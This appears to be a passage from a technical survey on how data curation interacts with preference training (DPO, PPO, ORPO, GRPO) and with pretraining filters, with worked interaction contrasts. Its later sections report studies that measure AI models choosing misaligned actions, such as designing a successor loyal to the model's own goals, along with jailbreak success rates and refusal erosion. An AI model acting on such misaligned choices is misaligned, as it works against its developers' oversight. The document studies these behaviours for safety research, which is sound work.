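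This is another reason to compare filtered preference pairs with a random subset of the same size. If a filter halves the dataset and the model improves, the cause may be that DPO stopped before it began to do harm. The best dataset size may also differ between DPO and PPO, so a developer who tests each combination of filter and algorithm has to search for the best size for each one.

The best size also depends on the benchmark. A developer who cares about competition mathematics would stop training later than one who cares about chat, and the two could disagree about whether a filter helps. The topics of the prompts don't predict which scores will improve. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of programming prompts, programming scores fell. They attribute this to the contrast between the two responses in each pair, which doesn't depend on the prompt's topic.

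### Olmo 3's preference pairs on a different architecture

The chip maker AMD later used Olmo 3's preference pairs to train its own model, Instella-MoE. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that DPO on these pairs at first made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The same recipe did not have this effect on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

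They traced the problem to load balancing, which adjusts the router so that no expert gets too many or too few tokens. They had set its strength for earlier stages with much higher learning rates. The peak rate in DPO was more than a thousand times lower than in SFT, so the model's other parameters changed slowly while load balancing kept moving tokens between experts. After DPO with load balancing, 54 percent of tokens had a different first-choice expert than in the SFT model. Without load balancing, 5 percent did, and DPO raised the average score over twelve benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7.

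So whether the pairs helped or hurt depended on a setting unrelated to preferences. If Liu and colleagues had stopped after the first run, they could reasonably have concluded that the pairs did not suit their SFT model. They don't give benchmark scores for the failed run, so readers can't calculate the size of this interaction. Load balancing alone might also have done the damage at that stage, whatever the data. Training with load balancing at the same learning rate on ordinary SFT examples would test that.

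Liu and colleagues also ran their own evaluation of the Olmo 3 reasoning models, and measured a much smaller benefit from DPO than Ettinger and colleagues did. On the same twelve benchmarks, DPO improved the 7B model's average score by 2.3 points in Ettinger and colleagues' evaluation and 0.5 in Liu and colleagues'. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 6.7 points in Ettinger and colleagues' evaluation but fell by 1.5 in Liu and colleagues'. The 1.8-point difference in average gain is larger than most of the average interactions that a reader can calculate from these reports. Calculating an interaction from four scores that come from different laboratories' evaluations could therefore show an interaction where none exists.

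## Experiments that vary post-training data and training method together

Several smaller studies have varied both the data and the training method. Each study scored all its models with the same evaluation, which avoids the mismatch between laboratories. Their models have between 124 million and 8 billion parameters. Most of the studies trained each model only once.

### Better preference pairs under DPO and PPO

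*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) crossed the quality of preference pairs with the choice of algorithm. A 160-million-parameter SFT model generated all the responses. For the high-quality pairs, it generated sixteen responses per prompt; the best was labeled chosen, and a random one of the other fifteen was labeled rejected. For the ordinary pairs, it generated only two, and the better one was labeled chosen. The mixed dataset used high-quality pairs for half its prompts and ordinary pairs for the other half. A public reward model, in place of human annotators, ranked the responses and scored the finished models.

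Morimura and colleagues trained five models for each combination of algorithm (DPO or PPO) and dataset (mixed or high-quality pairs). High-quality pairs led to higher rewards than mixed pairs with DPO, but the two datasets gave similar rewards with PPO. Better pairs therefore helped DPO more than PPO, which is a positive interaction if PPO is the baseline algorithm. The size of the interaction is uncertain because they plot the rewards but do not tabulate them.

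PPO uses the pairs only to train its reward model, so a mediocre chosen response can still be useful if it is better than the rejected one. DPO trains the model directly on the text of the pairs, and normally pushes the model toward the chosen response even if the model could already write a better one.

Morimura and colleagues also argue that DPO is more sensitive to the chosen response than to the rejected one. For a small update $\Delta\theta$ to the parameters, the probability of a response changes by about

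$$\Delta\pi(y) \approx \pi(y)\,\Delta\theta^{\top}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)$$

If the gradients for the two responses have equal length and are at right angles, DPO changes the two log-probabilities by equal and opposite amounts, so each probability changes in proportion to its size. If the chosen response is four times as likely as the rejected one, its probability changes four times as much. These assumptions were checked on 120 pairs of responses to a single open-ended prompt, "Let's talk about". Two answers to a specific question usually have more in common, so their gradients may not be at right angles.

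The experiment also changed more than the quality of the chosen responses. The average rewards in each dataset were:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality pairs | −0.95 | −2.79 | 1.84 |
| Mixed pairs | −1.55 | −2.98 | 1.43 |

The high-quality pairs had better chosen responses and a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. According to the delta learning principle behind Olmo 3's preference data, the gap matters more. To help tell which difference is responsible, a developer could make both responses in each pair worse by the same amount, keeping the gap at 1.84. If DPO still lost performance, the quality of the chosen responses would be the more likely cause.

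The settings favoured DPO because Morimura and colleagues chose them to optimise its performance. A poorly tuned PPO run might gain little from better pairs because it learns little from any pairs. The result also applies only to well-labelled data, since the same reward model ranked every pair. Wrong labels would degrade PPO's reward model too, so PPO's resilience here does not show that it is robust to labelling errors.

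### Filtering during DPO

Morimura and colleagues then added a filter to DPO. Before each pass through the data, the model generates a new response to every prompt, and a reward model trained on the same pairs scores both the new response and the chosen one. If the new response scores higher, the filter discards the pair, so the filter becomes stricter as the model improves. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on the mixed pairs did about as well as ordinary DPO on the high-quality pairs.

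A further experiment allows a reader to calculate how the filter's benefit depends on the data it starts with. A 2.8-billion-parameter model learned from preference datasets for helpfulness or harmlessness, in which either 25 or 50 percent of the responses came from the original dataset and the SFT model wrote the rest. The original responses scored higher on average. Each score below is an average over three seeds, and the standard errors of the contrasts assume independent runs:

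| Measure | Filter's gain with 25% original | Filter's gain with 50% original | Interaction contrast | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, reward | +0.52 | +0.13 | −0.39 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness, win rate | +8.5 | +2.7 | −5.8 | 1.9 |
| Harmlessness, reward | +0.54 | +0.49 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Harmlessness, win rate | +5.3 | +9.9 | +4.6 | 1.5 |

For helpfulness, the filter added less when the raw pairs were better, as one would expect if both changes reduce the number of poor chosen responses. For harmlessness, reward model scores showed almost no interaction, but in GPT-4o-judged win rates the filter helped more on the supposedly better data. Ordinary DPO's harmlessness win rate was lower with 50 percent original responses (85.6) than with 25 percent (89.1), so the original responses may not have been better by GPT-4o's standard.

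All these models used DPO, so the table does not show whether the gain from filtering overlaps with PPO's advantage over DPO. It might, because the filter gives DPO judgments from a reward model, which PPO already has. Running PPO on pairs with and without a fixed version of the filter would test this. The Olmo 3 comparison of preference pairs and sycophantic agreement leaves a similar question open, because a kind of pair that makes a model more sycophantic under DPO might not do so under PPO.

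### UltraMix and its filters

*When Data is the Algorithm* went further with curation but used only DPO. Its mix of five public datasets, UltraMix, uses the coherence filter to remove mislabelled pairs and a quality filter to keep clear, well-specified prompts. Task balancing then restores useful mathematics, programming and instruction-following examples that the filters removed.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both finetuned on the Tülu 3 SFT data, had these averages over fourteen benchmarks:

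| Preference data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Coherence filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Quality filter and task balancing | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Quality and coherence filters | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| All three steps | 56.04 | 62.05 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 53.96 | 59.56 |

Four of these rows form an approximate two-by-two design that varies coherence filtering and task balancing, with the quality filter always applied. For Llama, task balancing lowered the score by 0.43 points without the coherence filter and raised it by 1.88 with it, a difference of 2.3 points. For Qwen, task balancing raised the score by 0.61 points without the coherence filter and by 1.57 with it, a difference of about 1.0. The two steps therefore appear to strengthen each other, which matches the paper's more general conclusion about its filters.

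This pattern might be expected even without true synergy, because the full recipe had a tuning advantage over the other cells. The developers designed the task-balancing step after seeing where the mix with both filters did badly, then tested the new version on the same benchmarks. They did not similarly adjust the step for data without the coherence filter. Each cell also has only one reported run, and the datasets differ in size.

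Estimating the interaction between the quality and coherence filters requires another model, trained on the five datasets combined without either filter. If its score is $x$, the contrast is $x - 50.87$ for Llama and $x - 55.47$ for Qwen. Qwen scored 56.55 before DPO, so its contrast is positive unless the unfiltered mix lowered its score by more than 1.08 points. Llama's contrast would reach zero if the unfiltered mix raised its score by only 0.78 points. Some synergy is therefore likely for Qwen, but confirming it would require training the missing model.

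The Tülu 3 preference data cannot take the place of that model, because they are just one of the five sources. This explains an apparent conflict in the results. The coherence filter alone seems harmful in the table, since its mix scored about 2 points below the Tülu 3 data. But when the paper applied the filter to each of the five datasets separately and compared each with its own unfiltered version, scores rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points:

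| Dataset | Filter's gain, Llama | Filter's gain, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 preference data | +0.98 | +0.92 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.46 | +0.65 |
| ORPO mix | +0.87 | +0.57 |
| HelpSteer | +0.92 | +1.54 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.46 | +0.71 |

These gains are good evidence that the filter helps DPO, but they don't show that bad labels were the only problem. In most of the datasets, the reward model scored the rejected response higher than the preferred one in 20 to 30 percent of pairs. Removing those pairs also shortens training, and the experiment didn't control for this by training on a random subset of the same size.

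The paper also tested the mixes on six other SFT models. UltraMix beat the Tülu 3 data on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Less balanced data gave less consistent results. DPO on Code-Preference-Pairs raised Qwen's average by 1.6 points but lowered the average of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, by 1.4. So whether a preference dataset helps can depend on the model. The models differ in architecture, size and SFT data, and any of these could explain the difference.

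### SFT followed by DPO or ORPO

Li and colleagues varied the amount of SFT before preference training in their study of software vulnerabilities. Besides DPO, they used odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines imitation of the chosen response with a preference for it over the rejected one. Its loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

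The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over the tokens of the chosen response. The second is small when the model gives the chosen response much higher odds than the rejected one. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't use a reference model.

ORPO did better than DPO when both started from a model with one pass of SFT, but DPO did better after five. Li and colleagues plot the scores and give the relative improvement from one pass to five, which was 14.5 percent for ORPO, compared with the 34.9 percent already mentioned for DPO. If the final models in their results table are the ones that had five passes, dividing by these improvements gives the approximate scores after one:

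| | One pass of SFT | Five passes of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| **ORPO** | 13.2 | 15.1 |
| **DPO** | 12.6 | 16.9 |
| **DPO's advantage** | −0.6 | +1.8 |

The interaction contrast is about +2.5 points, with a crossover. This result could be due to chance, since Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The test set has 985 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, and the model succeeds on a pair only if it finds the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognises that the repaired version doesn't have it. Sampling error from these pairs alone could give each score a standard error of up to about 1.1 points, so the reversal after one pass is uncertain.

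ORPO's built-in SFT term could explain the crossover simply. After one pass, the model still has much to gain from imitating good answers, and ORPO continues that training while DPO does not. After five passes, the model has less to gain from imitation. But the algorithms may also have used different data. DPO's pairs came from the SFT model and may have changed with each checkpoint, whereas ORPO's pairs typically come from a stronger teacher model. Training both algorithms on the same pairs at each checkpoint would show whether the algorithms themselves cause the crossover.

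### How SFT examples affect the gain from preference training

The same study comes close to crossing SFT curation with preference training. Li and colleagues prepared SFT examples in two ways. In rejection sampling, the teacher model analyses the code eight times without knowing the answer, and a judge keeps the correct analyses. In rationalisation, the teacher receives the answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. Rationalisation provides examples even for vulnerabilities the teacher cannot find by itself, but the model finetuned on these examples learned to mention facts that were not in the code. Rejection sampling gave an SFT score about three times as high as rationalisation did.

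Their results table also includes two earlier methods, ReVD and R2VUL, which combine rationalised data with versions of DPO and ORPO. Together with the SFT results, this gives a rough comparison:

| SFT examples | SFT only | With DPO | With ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalised | about 5.0 | 4.6 (ReVD) | 5.4 (R2VUL) |
| Rejection-sampled | 15.0 | 16.9 | 15.1 |

DPO added 2.0 points with the better examples, while ReVD scored slightly below the model with rationalised SFT alone. The contrast is about +2.3 for DPO and −0.2, or practically zero, for ORPO. This suggests that DPO might need good SFT examples to help in this task, perhaps because the model otherwise writes too few correct analyses to make useful pairs.

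The comparison does not establish that. ReVD and R2VUL use different training procedures and preference data, so the two rows differ in more than their SFT examples. The 5.0 is also calculated from the reported relative improvement. A small experiment would settle the matter by using both sets of SFT examples with the same DPO procedure and recording the scores before and after DPO.

### Filtering prompts and arranging batches in reinforcement learning

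Li and colleagues ran a complete two-by-two comparison for GRPO, although it concerns reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. The data factor is their filter for prompts of extreme difficulty. The training factor is the way examples enter each batch, either at random or with the vulnerable and repaired versions together. These are the success rates, in percent:

| | Random batches | Paired batches | Gain from pairing |
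|---|---|---|---|
| **All prompts, one attempt** | 18.77 | 18.90 | +0.13 |
| **Filtered prompts, one attempt** | 16.02 | 17.07 | +1.05 |
| **All prompts, eight attempts** | 42.43 | 41.32 | −1.11 |
| **Filtered prompts, eight attempts** | 36.35 | 38.88 | +2.53 |

Pairing helped more after filtering, by 0.9 points for one attempt and 3.6 points for eight. The paired batches also moved from easy examples to hard ones, but this order alone did not help. Li and colleagues suggest that seeing both versions together teaches the model the small differences between them.

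Filtering lowered the score under both arrangements, and pairing recovered only part of the loss, so this positive interaction does not make the combination a good choice. The interaction for eight attempts is also close to its standard error from test sampling, which would be about 3.1 points if the four results were independent.

### SFT and DPO on the same labels

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. Its preference training method, DPO, received the same information as SFT because the right label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one.

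SFT alone reached 89.87 percent accuracy, DPO alone 89.46, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05. The paper does not give the accuracy of a model with neither. If that accuracy is $x$, the contrast (the gain from both methods together minus the sum of their separate gains) is $x - 89.28$. If that model guessed between two labels, it would score about 50 percent, and the contrast would be about −39 points. DPO alone would then have added almost 40 points, compared with the 0.2 it added after SFT.

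The formulas explain nearly all of this overlap. Let $z$ be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. With only two labels, the probability of the right one is $\sigma(z)$, so the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

The second follows the paper's version of DPO, which leaves out the reference model. At $\beta = 1$ the two would be identical. The paper used $\beta = 0.2$, which changes how much weight the model's errors receive but not what it learns from. The result is therefore a useful extreme case, but a poor guide to preference pairs that contain information the SFT data lacks.

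The paper's complete two-by-two design varies the finetuning method and the use of DPO, but not the data. It compares full finetuning with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. DPO raised accuracy from 87.70 to 88.48 with LoRA and from 89.87 to 90.05 with full finetuning, so the gain was 0.6 points smaller with full finetuning. DPO helped more where SFT had left more errors. The paper ran each setting once and selected the best checkpoints on the same examples used for these scores.

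In the paper's sonnet task, the 0.28-point gain from DPO on split prompts came from training with one rejected continuation for each of 65 prompts. Using up to five rejected continuations for the same prompts brought no improvement at any point in training. The smaller dataset's advantage is about as large as the standard deviation from random word choice, so this is weak evidence that repeating prompts does harm.

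### Filtering SFT data before reinforcement learning

Malladi and colleagues designed their SFT filter, TailSFT, for the reinforcement learning that follows. TailSFT records each example's loss before SFT begins. At every step, it skips the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen furthest since then and trains on the rest.

The aim is to give reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of a success in $K$ attempts is

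$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 15 percent when $p$ is 1 percent and 56 percent when $p$ is 5 percent. A small increase in $p$ on hard problems can therefore raise this chance a lot.

The first test used an artificial task in which a small model had to find a path through a network. Pretraining taught the model eight valid paths for each network, and SFT taught it a rule for choosing one. Models trained with ordinary SFT had the highest accuracy on a single attempt, but those trained with TailSFT or either of two simpler filters were more likely to find the right path within eight attempts.

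For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, TailSFT changed single-attempt accuracy by −1.7 to +1.3 points on six mathematics and programming benchmarks. The chance of success within sixteen attempts rose by 2.7 to 4.1 points on five of them and barely changed on the sixth. After GRPO, TailSFT's advantage in single-attempt accuracy was as large as 3.9 points on one benchmark. The filter's benefit seems to grow when reinforcement learning follows, as with the length filter for Olmo 3's preference pairs.

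The largest gain among several benchmarks overstates the typical one, so the average interaction is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Malladi and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a well-tuned filter of this kind covers the correct responses at least as well as ordinary SFT. This is a modest guarantee, because a sufficiently weak filter is the same as ordinary SFT. In the same theorem, they show that the filter can match or beat the best filter with one fixed threshold for all examples, which supports comparing each example with its own starting point. Neither result guarantees a higher score after reinforcement learning.

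### Sorting the results

The table begins with the strongest designs. Its contrasts use different measures and baselines, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Factors | Sign of the interaction | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Better preference pairs; DPO instead of PPO | Positive | Four cells, five runs each; rewards only plotted |
| Filter during DPO; better raw pairs | Negative for helpfulness, mixed for harmlessness | Four cells, three runs each; DPO throughout |
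| SFT filter; GRPO | Apparently positive | Matched models before and after GRPO; no preference training |
| Prompt filter; paired batches in GRPO | Positive, but within the noise | Four cells, one reported run each |
| LoRA replaced by full finetuning; DPO | Negative | Four cells, one run each; no data factor |
| Coherence filter; task balancing | Positive | Four approximate cells, one reported run each; DPO throughout |
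| More SFT; DPO instead of ORPO | Positive, with a crossover | Scores partly calculated; preference data may differ |
| Better SFT examples; preference training | Positive for DPO, near zero for ORPO | Cells from different training procedures |
| SFT; DPO on the same labels | Strongly negative | One cell missing; nearly identical losses |

The clearest negative results come from combining changes that correct the same errors, such as removing poor pairs from a dataset that already has fewer of them. The positive results come from more varied situations, and the better-controlled ones depend on how the later method uses its data. Only the comparison of rationalised and rejection-sampled examples varies both SFT curation and whether preference training is used, and it has the least control over other differences between its cells.

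## Pretraining data filters followed by preference training

The experiments that vary post-training data leave out the most expensive kind of curation, which is choosing the pretraining text. A developer considering a pretraining filter can ask two questions, and the answers can differ: whether the filter still changes the model's behaviour after preference training (a simple effect), and whether it changes how much preference training achieves (the interaction).

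### How an effect can persist while shrinking

Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without documents about AI. Their filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, and they replaced it with other documents. They then gave each model 2,671 invented scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The models chose the misaligned action in these percentages of cases:

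| | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered text** | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| **Filtered text** | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| **Reduction from the filter** | 13.8 | 4.1 |

The filtered model still makes fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model after post-training, but the gap shrinks from 13.8 points to 4.1, so the interaction contrast is −9.7. Gains in this section are reductions in unwanted behaviour, so a negative contrast still means that the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices by 9.8 points and the filtered model's by only 0.1.

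The size of the contrast depends on the prompt. The base models' prompts identified the model as an AI, but the post-trained models' prompts in this table did not. When Tice and colleagues added "You are an AI assistant", the post-trained rates were 41.0 and 31.4, which makes the filter's effect 9.6 points and the contrast −4.2. These prompts match the base models' more closely, but variation between prompt wordings alone could give this contrast a standard error of about 3 points. Tice and colleagues also pretrained each model only once, so the variance between seeds is unknown. The base models had neither SFT nor DPO, so the contrast reflects the two stages together.

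Adding text had a larger effect than removing it. When synthetic documents about AIs behaving well made up about 1 percent of the training text, the base model made misaligned choices 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 44.7 percent without them. Post-training narrowed this gap from 35.5 to 21.7 points, because it lowered the ordinary model's rate to 34.9 percent but raised the rate of the model with the added documents to 13.2 percent. Tice and colleagues attribute this to post-training safety data that mostly covers misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

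They also added the same documents to filtered text, giving a design with three factors and eight cells. In base models, the filter reduced misaligned choices by 13.8 points without the documents and 5.0 points with them. After post-training, the filter reduced misaligned choices by 4.1 points without the documents but increased them by 2.4 points when the documents were included. A developer who can add such documents therefore has little reason to apply the filter as well, at least for this behaviour. Whether the two gains overlap in the base models depends on the scale, because the filter's reduction is 8.8 points smaller with the documents but 0.25 larger in log-odds.

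### Two opposed expectations

Many safety researchers expect pretraining filters to help because they think preference training only masks what a model has learned. If so, a model that never saw harmful text should be safer after preference training, particularly when an attack or further finetuning weakens the mask. This view does not predict the sign of the interaction between filtering and preference training in ordinary tests. A perfect mask would bring filtered and unfiltered models to the same score, so the filter would appear to add nothing until something removed the mask.

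Some bad data may instead help. A model that has read a lot of toxic text may represent toxicity more clearly, which would give later training a better-defined target. If so, a filtered model could be safer than an unfiltered one before preference training but less safe after it.

### Evidence that later training masks

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early case for using preference feedback during pretraining. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens and used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity. Their most successful method, conditional training, put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence and then prompted the finished model with a "good" marker. The resulting text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Other models had ordinary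 pretraining for 50 or 90 percent of the tokens and feedback only for the rest, and none of them matched the models that had feedback throughout.

Korbak and colleagues concluded that it is better for a model to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. But they compared feedback in pretraining with feedback in finetuning and had no model that received both in separate stages, so their experiment cannot show whether the gains add up. The models given feedback in finetuning also got at most half as much feedback as the others, which could explain some of the difference. The finetuning was supervised because reinforcement learning had not given competitive results.

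Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested the mask more directly with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, added refusals and moral lessons, and tagged the harmful text that remained. They then applied SFT with safety examples to this model and to an ordinary one, without DPO. Finally, they finetuned both on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. Attacks succeeded at these rates, in percent:

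| | Base model | After safety SFT | After finetuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pretraining** | 44 | near zero | 38.8 |
| **Safety pretraining** | 11 | near zero | 8.4 |

Safety pretraining reduced the attack success rate by 33 points in the base models, by almost nothing after SFT, and by about 30 points after the subsequent mathematics finetuning. A floor effect hid the difference after SFT, so a developer who stopped testing there would have found a contrast of about −33 and wrongly concluded that safety SFT made safety pretraining redundant.

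The exact contrast is uncertain. Maini and colleagues describe the rates after SFT as near zero, but they also report that mathematics finetuning nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate, which would mean the rate was about 10 percent before that finetuning. They also tested the base models with unfinished texts and the later models with requests, so the rates in the first column were measured differently from those in the other two.

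Tice and colleagues tested for the same return by finetuning their post-trained models on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, but the misalignment rates stayed near their earlier values. One explanation is that post-training had suppressed less behavior that finetuning could bring back. It had lowered the unfiltered model's misaligned choices by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the prompt, whereas safety SFT had lowered the attack success rate by more than 30 points. The finetuning data may also matter, and swapping the two datasets between the experiments would test that.

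### Evidence that some bad data helps

The clearest crossover comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a loosely moderated forum, until these made up as much as 25 percent of the data. They trained two models with different seeds for each proportion. A toxicity-scoring service rated the models' responses to Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups, from 0 to 100:

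| Later treatment | Clean text | 10% toxic text | Reduction from leaving out toxic text | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 8.10 | |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | −3.05 | −11.15 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | −1.65 | −9.75 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | −11.41 | −19.51 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | −20.05 | −28.15 |

Leaving out the toxic text made the base model less toxic but made the model after DPO more toxic. On a second set of prompts, the contrast for DPO was −31.6, and the order of the two models again reversed. The model trained with toxic text had more room to improve, which would explain why it matched the clean model after DPO but not why it became less toxic.

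If DPO followed SFT, as it usually does, the table also shows that each stage accounts for about half of the contrast. Moving from no treatment to SFT contributes −9.75 points, and moving from SFT to DPO contributes −9.76.

The crossover is too large for seed variance to explain easily. If each score is an average over the two pretraining runs, the standard deviation between runs would have to be about 7 points for the Toxigen contrast to lie within two standard errors of zero. A more serious objection is that the toxic models saw more text in total, because the 4chan posts were added to the clean data. A third group trained with the same amount of extra clean text would control for this.

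Li and colleagues explain the result through the way a network stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so some of their directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. At 0, a developer could change the concept without affecting any other, and at 1 it would share its direction with another concept. In a tiny artificial network, a rare pattern became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In the language models, simple classifiers that read toxicity from the network's internal activity were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, when 25 percent of the pretraining text was toxic. The number of parts that represented toxicity especially well also increased.

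This explanation suits steering best, because steering shifts the activity of 30 selected parts of the network along the toxicity direction as the model generates text, while DPO never explicitly uses that direction. The DPO scores fit the explanation, but nobody has shown that a clearer representation of toxicity caused them. Adding more toxic text also did not keep helping, since the Toxigen score after DPO fell to 26.88 with 15 percent toxic text but rose to 29.34 with 20 percent.

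A similar crossover appears in Tice and colleagues' results when they added documents about misaligned AIs. With these documents throughout pretraining, the base model made more misaligned choices than the ordinary one (50.8 percent compared with 44.7), but after post-training it made fewer (26.9 compared with 34.9). The timing of the documents mattered:

| Documents about misaligned AIs | Base model | After SFT and DPO | Reduction from post-training |
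|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.7 | 34.9 | 9.8 |
| Throughout pretraining | 50.8 | 26.9 | 23.9 |
| In midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 22.6 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 27.8 |

Post-training removed 23 to 28 points of misalignment from every model trained on documents about misaligned AIs, more than twice as much as from the ordinary model. But only the model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up better than the ordinary one, because the other two started so much worse. Bad data can therefore make misalignment easier to remove but still leave more of it after post-training. With one run per model, the better result could also be due to chance. That model's misalignment fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on these documents, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for the drop.

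Maini and colleagues found evidence against plain filtering in an experiment that otherwise favours the masking view. They pretrained a model only on text with the best safety rating. After SFT and mathematics finetuning, attacks on it succeeded 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for the model trained on raw text. Adding rewritten harmful pages to the safe text lowered the rate to 33.6 percent, adding refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 percent. All of these models had the same later training, so the results show how each kind of text affected attack success after that training, but not how the text and the training interacted.

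### A difference that appears only during preference training

In the experiments so far, the effect of the pretraining text was visible before post-training began. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found an effect that was not visible at that point. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens and trained each of several copies on 500 million more tokens from a different source. One source was ordinary web text and another was safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Every copy then received the same SFT and the same DPO on UltraFeedback pairs.

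After SFT, the two models refused harmful requests at rates within about a point of each other, and the safety-text model was not ahead. DPO then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 in the safety-text model. The difference between these drops, which Lu and colleagues call protection, is the interaction contrast, +8.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds. Because every model had SFT, the contrast measures only how DPO interacts with the pretraining data, which makes this the cleanest test of preference training among these experiments. The seeds cover SFT, DPO and evaluation but apparently not the pretraining window, so a peculiarity of one pretraining run could contribute to the contrast. A repetition with Pythia, another 1-billion-parameter model, makes that less likely. DPO lowered refusal there by 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after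 safety text, although the two models' refusal rates already differed before DPO.

The protection extended beyond preference training. When the models were trained with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model. Neither GRPO nor DPO was meant to affect refusal.

The timing of the safety text also mattered. When the same safety text and filtered web text were used in both orders, DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points if the safety text came last and 35.9 points if it came first. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found no single best time to begin. With ordinary text generation, models were often most robust when safety interventions started 20 to 60 percent of the way through pretraining, especially after later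 finetuning on harmless data. When the generation method steered away from unsafe text, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked better.

The protection also depends on the amount of safety text relative to the training before it. When the 500 million tokens of safety text were about 1 percent of the training so far, protection on the unfiltered set of test prompts was 9.1 points. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount after 504 billion tokens, protection was 3.0 points (standard deviation 4.5), and after 4 trillion tokens it was about 0.5. A developer with a fully trained model might need tens of billions of tokens of safety text to reach 1 percent, and nobody has tested whether that would restore the effect.

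The safety-text model's higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean it is safer. It also refused more of the harmless requests, and a classifier's harmfulness scores for the responses differed at most weakly between the models.

### Whether the findings conflict

The table gives each text's effect as a reduction in unwanted behaviour, or for Lu and colleagues as an increase in refusal:

| Change to pretraining text | Later training | Effect before, in points | Effect after, in points |
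|---|---|---|---|
| AI documents removed (Tice and colleagues) | SFT and DPO | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| Documents about aligned AIs added (Tice and colleagues) | SFT and DPO | 35.5 | 21.7 |
| Toxic posts left out (Li and colleagues) | DPO | 8.1 | −11.4 |
| Several safety changes together (Maini and colleagues) | Safety SFT | 33 | about 0, then 30 after mathematics finetuning |
| Safety text placed last (Lu and colleagues) | DPO, after SFT | about −1 | about 7 |

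These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments measured different safety behaviours. Li's and Lu's teams both applied DPO with UltraFeedback pairs to 1-billion-parameter models. In one experiment it made the models' text less toxic, and in the other it made them much less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model can show both changes by answering a dangerous question politely. A filter could therefore weaken the effect of preference training on one measure and strengthen it on another.

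The studies also differ in how much of the targeted text their unfiltered data contained. Li and colleagues compared almost no toxic text with 10 percent, far more than an ordinary web dataset would contain after basic cleaning. Their result shows that removing all toxic text can be a mistake, but not that developers should leave a typical dataset unfiltered. Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI from data that contained a natural amount of it, and the filter still helped slightly after post-training.

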